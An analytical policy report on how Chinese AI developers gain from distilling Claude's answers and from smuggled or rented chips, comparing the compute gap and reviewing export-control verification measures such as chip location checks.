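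If these campaigns helped the laboratories a great deal, it must have been through the content of the answers.

### What students learned in experiments

A weak model can improve greatly by training on stronger models' output. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from Claude, GPT and Gemini. Its score on school-level word problems rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to 3.43%. The near-zero starting score suggests that the model could not yet set out an answer properly, so part of the gain probably came from learning the format.

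On harder competition problems, questions with final answers alone brought the same student to 11%. The three teachers' reasoning raised that to only 12% to 16%, a gain of at most five points.

A student model that is already good may gain nothing. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained a capable 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from a 14-billion-parameter model of a later generation. The student's mathematics score went from 68.4% to 67.8%, and its programming score fell by three points. Removing the reasoning from the training data cut the mathematics score to 31.4%, which largely explains why American companies hide their models' reasoning and why Chinese laboratories work so hard to get it. The student's failure to improve is weaker evidence about the campaigns, because Claude Opus is much further ahead of its students than this teacher was.

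The student model's size also limits how much it can learn from its teacher. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters stayed below its teacher regardless of changes to the data or the length of training, while one with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher. A laboratory that wants to reproduce more of Claude's abilities may therefore need a larger model, which takes more chips to train and run.

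*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for a developer short of chips. A 9-billion-parameter student that had learned from a stronger model through text alone scored 30.3 on difficult software tasks without help, against 30.6 for a 35-billion-parameter model of the same generation. In a separate comparison, the full method scored 59.8, imitating the teacher's responses scored 55.4, and learning from the student's own successes without the teacher scored 52.1. The teacher therefore helped most when the student practised on its own attempts, and the developer has to supply the chips for that practice.

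All these student models were tiny compared with Kimi K3 or the largest Qwen models. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. Its experiments may be closer to the real case than any of these, but it has published no figures.

### Why the number of exchanges is a poor guide

Only some of a developer's exchanges with Claude become training examples. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges from ten days in June, most of them used to clean up text the company had already collected. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build training environments and study new model designs, and SenseTime's staff used it to write distillation software and monitor training runs. These uses save valuable engineering time, but they don't train the developer's model on Claude's answers.

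A single programming task can also take a hundred exchanges, as the model reads files, runs tests and corrects its mistakes. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover about 1.5 million tasks. For comparison, OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset for training reasoning models, has 1.2 million prompts, according to the RLHF Book.

Quality matters at least as much as quantity. Lambert points to many cases in which a good teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. In his later piece, he adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble replacing older, weaker teachers with newer ones.

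One rough comparison supports his objection. Desai and colleagues tested how well models could tell human writing and ideas from a machine's, a skill that correlated closely with general ability across 61 models. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 82% on prose and 76% on ideas. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only slightly higher, at 83% and 79%, although Anthropic had counted almost seven times as many exchanges for Moonshot. This is weak evidence, because the counts cover different periods and leave out any exchanges Anthropic failed to detect.

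Low counts of exchanges can also go out of date. In February Lambert reasonably dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but in July DeepSeek made 80 times as many in two weeks.

### Would the laboratories fall behind without it?

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American AI company Zyphra, which also distils models, argues that cutting off access would not severely hurt Chinese laboratories. Answers collected from another company's model mostly give a new model a starting point, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts in China to write solutions, as American laboratories do, but they use Claude because it is cheaper and quicker.

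Starting from a teacher's answers does save some computing, however. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a student with 30 billion active parameters solves one in 1,000 attempts at a new kind of task, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Collecting one success for each of a million tasks would take about 190 H100-years at 10% utilisation. If fine-tuning on a teacher's answers first raises the success rate to one in ten, the same job would take about two. That saving matters to a start-up with 1,000 chips, but much less to Alibaba. If the student never succeeds, extra chips don't help, and the developer needs examples from a better model or a person.

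Lambert reaches a similar view from experience. He thinks distillation is most useful when a lab moves into a field where it is far behind, citing a physics benchmark on which American models have a large lead. An enormous amount of work remains after distillation. He expects distillation to matter less over time, because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a model's final ability.

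Distillation also can't supply unpublished methods, since a developer who sees what Claude writes learns little about how Anthropic trained it. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power, and it doubts that labs with less will find new methods faster.

The agencies' phrase "critical core" therefore looks too strong, at least for the companies with the most chips and engineers. Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models is harder to reject, because it could be true of coding and tool use without being true of everything else. A laboratory could settle the question by training the same large model with and without Claude's answers, then putting both versions through the same reinforcement learning, but nobody has published such an experiment.

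Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, expects a temporary setback if developers lose this access. He thinks independent laboratories would suffer most, because large technology companies can fall back on their own data, such as ByteDance's videos or the records from Xiaomi's devices. By that reasoning, Moonshot would lose more than Alibaba, even though Anthropic counted more than six times as many exchanges for Alibaba as for Moonshot.

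## Comparing evasion with the compute gap

By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese developers could use about 2.8 million H100e at the start of 2026. Just over half came from smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Most of the renting was lawful at the time, but this comparison counts it as evasion because it got round the purpose of the controls.

| Source | H100e | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 16% |
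| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 100% |

Huawei supplied most of the domestic chips. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, together equivalent to 701,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip company T-Head comes next with 70,500, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. Several smaller makers supplied the rest.

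The companies whose sales Epoch AI tracks had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. If Chinese developers had only their legal imports and domestic chips, they would have 1.36 million H100e against 18.6 million for everyone else, a lead of about 14 to 1. Smuggling and rental together cut the lead to about 6 to 1. Rental contributed more, since it alone would cut the lead to about 7 to 1, while smuggling alone would cut it to about 10 to 1.

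Evasion reduces the absolute difference between the two sides by just 17%, from 17.3 million H100e to 14.3 million. The ratio falls by more than half only because China has so few chips to begin with. Smuggling alone closes about 5% of the difference, even though each smuggled chip counts twice, as a gain for China and a loss for everyone else.

Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling give a wider range of results. The table leaves ChinaTalk's other figures unchanged.

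| Smuggled chips, H100e | Lead over China, without rented chips | Lead over China, with rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 290,000 (Epoch AI, low) | 11.1 to 1 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk, median) | 10.0 to 1 | 6.0 to 1 |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 8.9 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 1,600,000 (Epoch AI, high) | 5.7 to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |

Epoch AI describes its median estimate of smuggled compute as roughly a third of China's total, but the share is closer to a fifth if the total includes rented chips. Uncertainty about rental affects the gap about as much as uncertainty about smuggling. In ChinaTalk's range, the rest of the world's lead over China is 7.3 to 1 if China rents 600,000 H100e and 4.5 to 1 if it rents 1.8 million. Under the highest smuggling estimate in the table, everyone else still has four times as much computing power as China.

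### What these ratios leave out

The rest of the world includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states as well as the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If 72% of the 20 million H100e were in the United States, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China without evasion and 5 times as much with it.

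A chip's location is only a rough guide to who uses it, because American companies also run data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent some chips in America. The gap looks starker when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100e, nearly twice the total ChinaTalk finds for all Chinese developers from every source.

The world total is also approximate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction that cut about 1 million H100e from its estimate of global chip ownership. Using 19 million instead of 20 million would change the lead only slightly, to 13 to 1 without evasion and 5.7 to 1 with it.

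H100e measures arithmetic speed and doesn't account for differences in memory and software. It undervalues the H20s that Chinese companies bought for inference, but also the newest American systems, which have much faster memory and links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most of those newer systems are outside China, so counting in H100e probably understates how far behind China is in inference.

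ChinaTalk doubts that the performance of Chinese chips matches their specifications in practice. If they deliver half the specified performance, the lead would be about 20 to 1 instead of 14 to 1 without evasion, but only about 7 to 1 instead of 6 to 1 with it. Poor domestic chips would make evasion more valuable, because almost everything Chinese companies smuggle or rent is Nvidia hardware with mature software.

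The smuggled chips are also much better for training than most of the legal ones. Among the legal imports, only the H800s, about 116,000 chips, match the H100's arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought in nearly four times as much computing power as those H800s in 2024 and 2025, mostly in chips of the H100's generation or newer.

### Does demand for chips confirm the total?

ChinaTalk's demand-side study, which also reached 2.8 million H100e, has four steps:

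- Chatbots, business software, video recommendations, surveillance and other inference keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock.
- Inference chips are busy about 55% of the time, so the work takes about 431,000 of them.
- Training needs another 128,000, which brings the minimum to about 558,000.
- Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are running at any moment, since others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for work. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

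The last step seems to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips idle between runs. The number running would be 237,000 for inference and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing their total by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

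The 20% is a guess. ChinaTalk thinks it could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. By its method, that range puts the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million, so the match with the first study is mostly luck.

A reader's comment under the first article provides a more useful check. It cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but only about 800,000 if they counted 8-bit operations. It's unclear from the comment which they used, or whether they included smuggled chips.

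### Additions in 2026

The gap probably widened in 2026, because the rest of the world added chips much faster than China could. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, which it makes with Google. That is about three times Epoch AI's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

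If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, as in Epoch AI's latest measurement, it would rise from 20 million H100e to about 52 million. China would need 4.5 million more H100e to keep its share, and the likely sources would supply far less.

**Domestic chips.** Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia can't have sold more than the 32 million H100e added worldwide, so Huawei's output must be below 1.3 million H100e, and probably far below, because Google's TPUs and other chips make up a large part of the 32 million. The 1.3 million is therefore a generous allowance for all Chinese makers together.

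**Smuggled chips.** At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, smugglers would add 480,000 H100e.

**Legal imports.** Grunewald's estimate of H200 deliveries to the mainland by November, cited earlier, is about 40,000.

Together these add at most 1.8 million H100e. The lead at the end of 2026 would be about 10 to 1 if rentals stayed at ChinaTalk's estimate of a million, and about 8 to 1 if they doubled. To hold the lead at 6 to 1, Chinese companies would have had to rent 3.7 times as much as before, but the US government restricted large rentals in November.

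### Licensed chips that stayed in Hong Kong

Legal sales could have changed this balance more than smuggling did. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports, from data that a House committee released, that the US Commerce Department approved the export of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had applied to ship more than 3.4 million. If each chip counts as one H100e, the approved chips would have added nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggled chips.

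Hardly any H200s reached China in the first half of the year. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). A month later the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Tom's Hardware, which covered the report in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, adds that China's economic planning agency has to approve every purchase.

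By then, Beijing was the main obstacle. Its regulators wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips, up to 100,000 each, in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the city can't power them. At ten kilowatts per eight-GPU server, they would need about 750 megawatts before cooling.

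Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of foreign chips for training but should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. This policy protects the market for domestic chipmakers while letting developers buy some of the chips that are hardest to replace.

Nvidia then stopped shipping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no plans for more. She gave no reason. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for 80,000 chips, about twice as many as Grunewald thinks had reached the mainland. It could not have paid for the 600,000 in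 Hong Kong, since that would be only $4,000 each, so most of that stock presumably still belonged to Nvidia or its partners.

If Beijing, Washington and Nvidia all allowed China to use those 600,000 chips, it would gain more computing power than ChinaTalk estimates smugglers brought in over two years.

### How short of chips are Chinese companies?

Prices suggest that the shortage got much worse in 2026. A person familiar with the trade told Reuters that an eight-GPU H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. At 6.67 yuan to the dollar, that is about $112,000 per GPU, compared with roughly $50,000 for smuggled GPUs in the earlier deals. Sellers were offering servers with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for more than 20 million yuan each.

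These figures are asking prices reported by one person, so actual sale prices may have been lower. But if smugglers could easily have met demand, competition between them should have stopped prices from tripling.

Orders for a weaker chip also suggest that Chinese companies are short of H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which Nvidia designed for workstations and can still sell to China, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). One source said Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers expect only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027. Customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so 3 million is a poor measure of real demand. But companies with a good supply of H200s would have little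 reason to wait for workstation cards.

Chinese AI executives have complained about the chip shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Executives have some interest in explaining away a lag, but Lin's remark also went against Alibaba's interest in reassuring its investors.

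### Enough for a frontier training run

A shortage of this kind doesn't stop a Chinese company from training one very large model. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the level at which California's AI safety law begins to treat a model as a frontier model:

- At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 396 trillion operations per second, so a cluster of 10,000 does about 4 × 10^18.
- At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 25 million seconds, or 290 days.

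Few companies would wait 290 days, since their rivals would release several models in the meantime. But a single large smuggling scheme or rental contract can cut the wait by more than half. The servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in the spring of 2025 held about 16,000 GPUs. If half were B200s, they had the computing power of about 28,000 H100s and could finish the run in about 105 days, provided they all ended up in one data centre. Tencent's rented cluster in Japan, with 15,000 B200s, would take about 78 days.

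Some of the best American models needed less compute than this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added in the article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (published by Anthropic), that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. So a Chinese company with 10,000 smuggled H100s, enough time and the same methods could in principle have trained one of them.

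Kaplan writes in the same article that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, yet he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers use chips to find better algorithms. They test new mixes of training data, model designs and kinds of reinforcement learning, mostly on smaller models. Many ideas fail, and some that work on a small model fail on a larger one, so researchers have to test the promising ones repeatedly on larger and larger models.

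Final training runs are a small part of a leading laboratory's use of chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of this went into the final runs of released models.

Suppose a new model needs a final training run of 10^26 operations and 50 experiments, each a fiftieth the size of that run. Together, the experiments take as much computing as the final run. A laboratory with 30,000 H100s would need about 195 days for the experiments and the run. One with six times as many chips could finish in about 33 days, then use what it had learned to start on the next model. The first laboratory might well skip half the experiments, and would learn less.

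ChinaTalk's demand study suggests that compute in China is tight. It estimates that all Chinese developers use about 298 million H100e-hours a year on training. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million, so the total is enough for roughly four such runs. The study estimates only 50 million hours for research experiments across all of China, less than one such run takes. These figures are guesses based partly on a single published run by DeepSeek, but they fit Lin's complaint.

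Serving users also takes chips away from research, and unlike the work of a training run, this work grows with every new customer. At the rate ChinaTalk assumes, 800,000 tokens per H100e-hour, a business that uses a trillion tokens a year needs about 143 H100s running continuously. According to ChinaTalk, the world's use of tokens has grown about fivefold a year. If Chinese inference grew that fast in 2026, ChinaTalk's method implies that China would need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year, or 6 million after removing the double allowance for idle chips. The additions described above would bring China to between 4.7 million and 5.7 million. More efficient models could reduce the need, though cheaper answers also tend to attract more use.

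A company in this position can raise its prices, limit how much its customers use, serve a smaller model, or delay training its next model. Each choice reduces either its revenue or the quality of its later models, even if it has enough chips for the training run itself.

### Do the controls work?

Reports usually put the best Chinese models about six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to fourteen. These comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any better model that a company has not released.

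That lag is shorter than one would expect from the difference in chips. A stock of chips growing 2.6-fold a year takes about 22 months to grow sixfold and 33 months to grow fourteenfold. If capability depended only on the number of chips, Chinese models would be nearly two years behind with evasion and almost three without it. Growth was faster in 2023, so both figures are somewhat too high, but the corrected figures would still be well above nine months. Published research, efficient engineering and distillation probably help shorten the lag. A Chinese company can also concentrate its chips on a few models that score well on benchmarks, while American companies use many of theirs to serve far more paying customers.

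Critics who think the controls leak too much see a seven-month lag as a poor result for so much regulation. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that many American lawmakers consider the rules too weak and full of loopholes. One of them, Michael Lawler, told Congress that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. Rental supplied more than twice as much computing power as smuggling by ChinaTalk's figures, which supports his point.

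DeepSeek is the critics' best example of smuggling. The Information reported in December 2025 that the company was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Suppliers had allegedly installed the servers in data centres outside China, then taken them apart and sent the pieces in. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that such a scheme seemed far-fetched. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells. Neither report included documents that outsiders could check.

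If the reports are true, the controls failed to keep banned chips from DeepSeek, one of China's best laboratories, but did make them expensive and awkward to get. DeepSeek would not have bought servers in pieces if it could have ordered as many Blackwells as it wanted. The case is good evidence that the controls can't prevent a particular model from being developed, though there is no evidence in it that DeepSeek had enough chips for its research and its users.

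It is harder to say how much of the gap the controls caused, because some of it would exist without them. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than American companies anyway. That explanation fits start-ups better than ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which ordered more than $35 billion of workstation cards alone. In 2026, China's own government also kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that the US government had approved.

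The other main objection is that the controls help Huawei. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). By his account, Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% to zero. Huawei has taken part of that market. Epoch AI finds that it overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper. Steady sales at home give Huawei money for research and customers who will fix and improve its software, both of which Nvidia had for years.

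IFP, which favours restricting exports of powerful chips, replies that Huawei's problem is production. Separate controls keep advanced chipmaking equipment from Chinese factories, so they can't make enough AI chips, and extra demand does little to raise output. IFP also expects Beijing to create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington sells. The H200 episode supports this, since Beijing turned away most of the chips when it could have imported them. Years of American restrictions may have taught Beijing to distrust American suppliers, as Huang's defenders could argue, but in that case lifting the controls now would not bring the old market back.

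So far the production figures support IFP's view. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the American data centre that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. Huawei's output is already less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that figure to fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. But if Chinese companies learn to make enough fast memory, or smugglers supply it, Huawei could use its protected market to produce many more chips, and Huang's objection would become much stronger.

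## Choosing measures against each route

An enforcer can act when a seller takes an order, after the chips arrive, when a customer rents them, or when someone uses a model that runs on them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten measures for chips and data centres that could start within about a year. It rates the effectiveness of each as low, medium or high, based on the authors' judgement rather than tests. It argues that a measure is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler can get round it.

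### Checking customers before a sale

Sellers already collect a customer's name, address, declared affiliations and financial statements. For risky orders, Avellar and Grunewald would add the shareholders, the directors, the intended use and the address where the chips will run. Software would then compare the names with US blacklists and look for hidden owners. Avellar and Grunewald rate this measure as medium, because a sophisticated buyer can hide behind companies that the databases miss.

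Exporters bear most of the cost. Honest young companies also suffer, since their short records may make them look like front companies. Smugglers can adapt by buying an established business or leasing a real data centre that is too small for the order. Both take time and money, which limits how many large schemes one group can run.

The law gives sellers only a partial incentive to look further. A seller who notices a warning sign has to ask about it and may not deliberately avoid the answer. But Nvidia and the server makers aren't normally liable for what a distributor's customers do later, unless they know of the plan. Outside audits of a seller's checks would help in cases like Super Micro's, where a senior executive allegedly pressured the compliance staff.

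Nvidia has recently gone further with neoclouds by demanding a list of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips, according to a report by The Information cited in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). It can also take chips back if the data centre is late. This should help prevent smuggling, because servers in crates are easier to move than servers in use. Nvidia can demand this because customers want more chips than it can supply, so it would have less power over them if chips became plentiful.

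### Inspecting chips after delivery

An inspector needs to check only a few chips to catch a large diversion. Suppose a third of a customer's chips are missing, and the inspector picks ten serial numbers at random from the delivery list. The chance that all ten are there is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip.

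Inspectors have a harder time confirming that the ten chips they are shown are the ten on the list, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors confirm a chip's identity by having it answer a cryptographic challenge while it is running. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be in the building. BIS has records of what exporters shipped, but it doesn't generally require customers to keep an inventory of their current chips.

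BIS couldn't visit every site even if visits always worked. In 2023 it had a single export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the whole bureau in the 2027 financial year, less than the value of the servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent to China in about three weeks. Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave BIS short of resources. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work, though no such system exists yet.

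Video inspections are cheaper, but AI-generated video makes them less reliable. An auditor can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which is difficult to fake in real time.

A more original idea is for BIS to pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. At a site with 10,000 GPUs, ten such requests a year would have the same 98% chance of exposing the diversion of a third of the chips. Operators already remove more chips than that. In one study of 1,056 GPUs, about 0.45% were replaced each year because of faults, which would be 45 a year at a site of this size.

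A smuggler could fly a requested chip back from China within the deadline, but would have to take it out of a working server and carry it across two borders, ten times a year for each customer. Swapping serial numbers would be easier, so embassy staff would need to know how to read the number stored in the chip. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few risky countries, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

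### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

Location verification could check chips continuously without a visit. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance:

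distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 1 millisecond after the signal is sent, the round trip is at most 300 km, so the chip is within 150 km of the sender. Light in optical fibre moves at about two thirds of that speed, so the limit over fibre is about 100 km.

Reply time alone can show that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because a busy network can also slow the reply from a nearby chip.

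A rough location measurement is enough to detect chips smuggled from Malaysia to China. If a landmark in Singapore accepts only replies that arrive within 10 milliseconds, a chip that passes must be within 1,500 km, even if the signal travels at the speed of light. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 1,900 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Johor, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. An error of that size would matter near the border between Vietnam and China, but not in Johor.

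In the main attack, a smuggler leaves a relay computer at the approved site, which forwards the landmark's challenge to the chip in China and returns the chip's signed reply. The relay adds delay, but the landmark has to tolerate some delay anyway, because replies from chips that are still at their approved sites also pass through server software and the internet. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each extra millisecond of tolerance hides about 100 km of fibre.

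One simulation tested chips that reply over a mobile network. On ordinary 5G, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the cut-off was 39.28 milliseconds, enough in theory to hide a relay of about 3,900 km, so a chip in Shenzhen could pass for one in Johor. A low-delay version of 5G cut the gap to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km. But each simulated cell served only one chip, and a data centre has thousands. The system would also need a radio inside every GPU package, so it can't help with chips already on sale.

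The simpler version, which runs over existing networks, is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, the running cost is $25 to $125 per chip a year, compared with a grey-market price of about $50,000 per chip. An earlier prototype worked on Nvidia's H100.

However, a chip can reply to the landmark only when it is running and connected, so the check cannot locate a chip that is packed in a crate or that a smuggler keeps disconnected. Enforcers therefore have to treat a missing reply as a warning sign and respond, for example by refusing to let the customer have more chips. That threat works on a cloud company that wants to keep growing, but a front company set up for one big order has little to lose from it.

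### False alarms and fears of a kill switch

Rajaraman and colleagues set their cut-off so that one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. If 100,000 chips each replied once an hour, there would be about 2,400 false failures a day. An older design they discuss would erase a chip's key after a failure, which would gradually disable honest customers' hardware.

Their alternative suspends the chip until it passes another check, and reports it only if it fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If accidental failures are independent, the chance of a false report is about one in a million for each set of 1,000 checks, or roughly one false report a year among those 100,000 chips. But real failures often happen at the same time. A damaged cable could make every chip in a building fail at once, so an investigator would still have to look at the pattern of failures before accusing anyone.

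The security objection is strongest against designs that can switch a chip off. Anyone who took over such a system could halt a hospital's or a bank's servers, and foreign governments may not want to give Washington that power. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A system that only measures location is much less dangerous, but an attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify its measurements. Operators may also object to telling an American company where all their hardware is.

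### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free GPU management software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software checks the identity and location of GPUs but can't switch them off remotely. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not given a start date or said whether customers must install it on older chips.

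Rajaraman and colleagues point out that an operator can disable or remove software of this kind, so the effectiveness of Nvidia's requirement depends on how the company treats customers who stop reporting. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, relays a report that Southeast Asian cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, which gives them a commercial reason to stay in it.

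Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff told him privately the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its software makes the association's objection harder to believe.

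The act is now part of the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, which congressional leaders released late on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and still needed final votes in both chambers. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

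The act may achieve less than its supporters hope. In the March version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and could choose periodic inspections instead of signal delay. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler can prepare for a predictable inspection. Commerce therefore has a good reason to insist on surprise visits, which the wording allows but doesn't require. The act also can't locate chips already in China.

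### Checking who rents the chips

A data centre operator can keep checking its customers for as long as they rent, and can cut them off, but it first has to find out who owns them. Since November 2026, operators have needed to know whether a large customer has a Chinese parent company. A front company can hide this from them, as it can from a chip seller.

Operators could also report how much computing each customer used. Avellar and Grunewald would have them do this twice a year, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the time they ran. This would catch large training runs that a limit on the number of chips misses. A customer with 750 H100s, just below the November threshold, could train the model in the earlier example, with 30 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, in about 105 days at 40% utilisation.

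Customers could respond by spreading their work over several operators. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. This would burden small operators and reveal commercial secrets, so Avellar and Grunewald would limit audits to large customers in risky countries.

The Cloud Security Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A company that reports a customer may lose that customer's business, so voluntary reporting would probably miss many of the cases that matter most.

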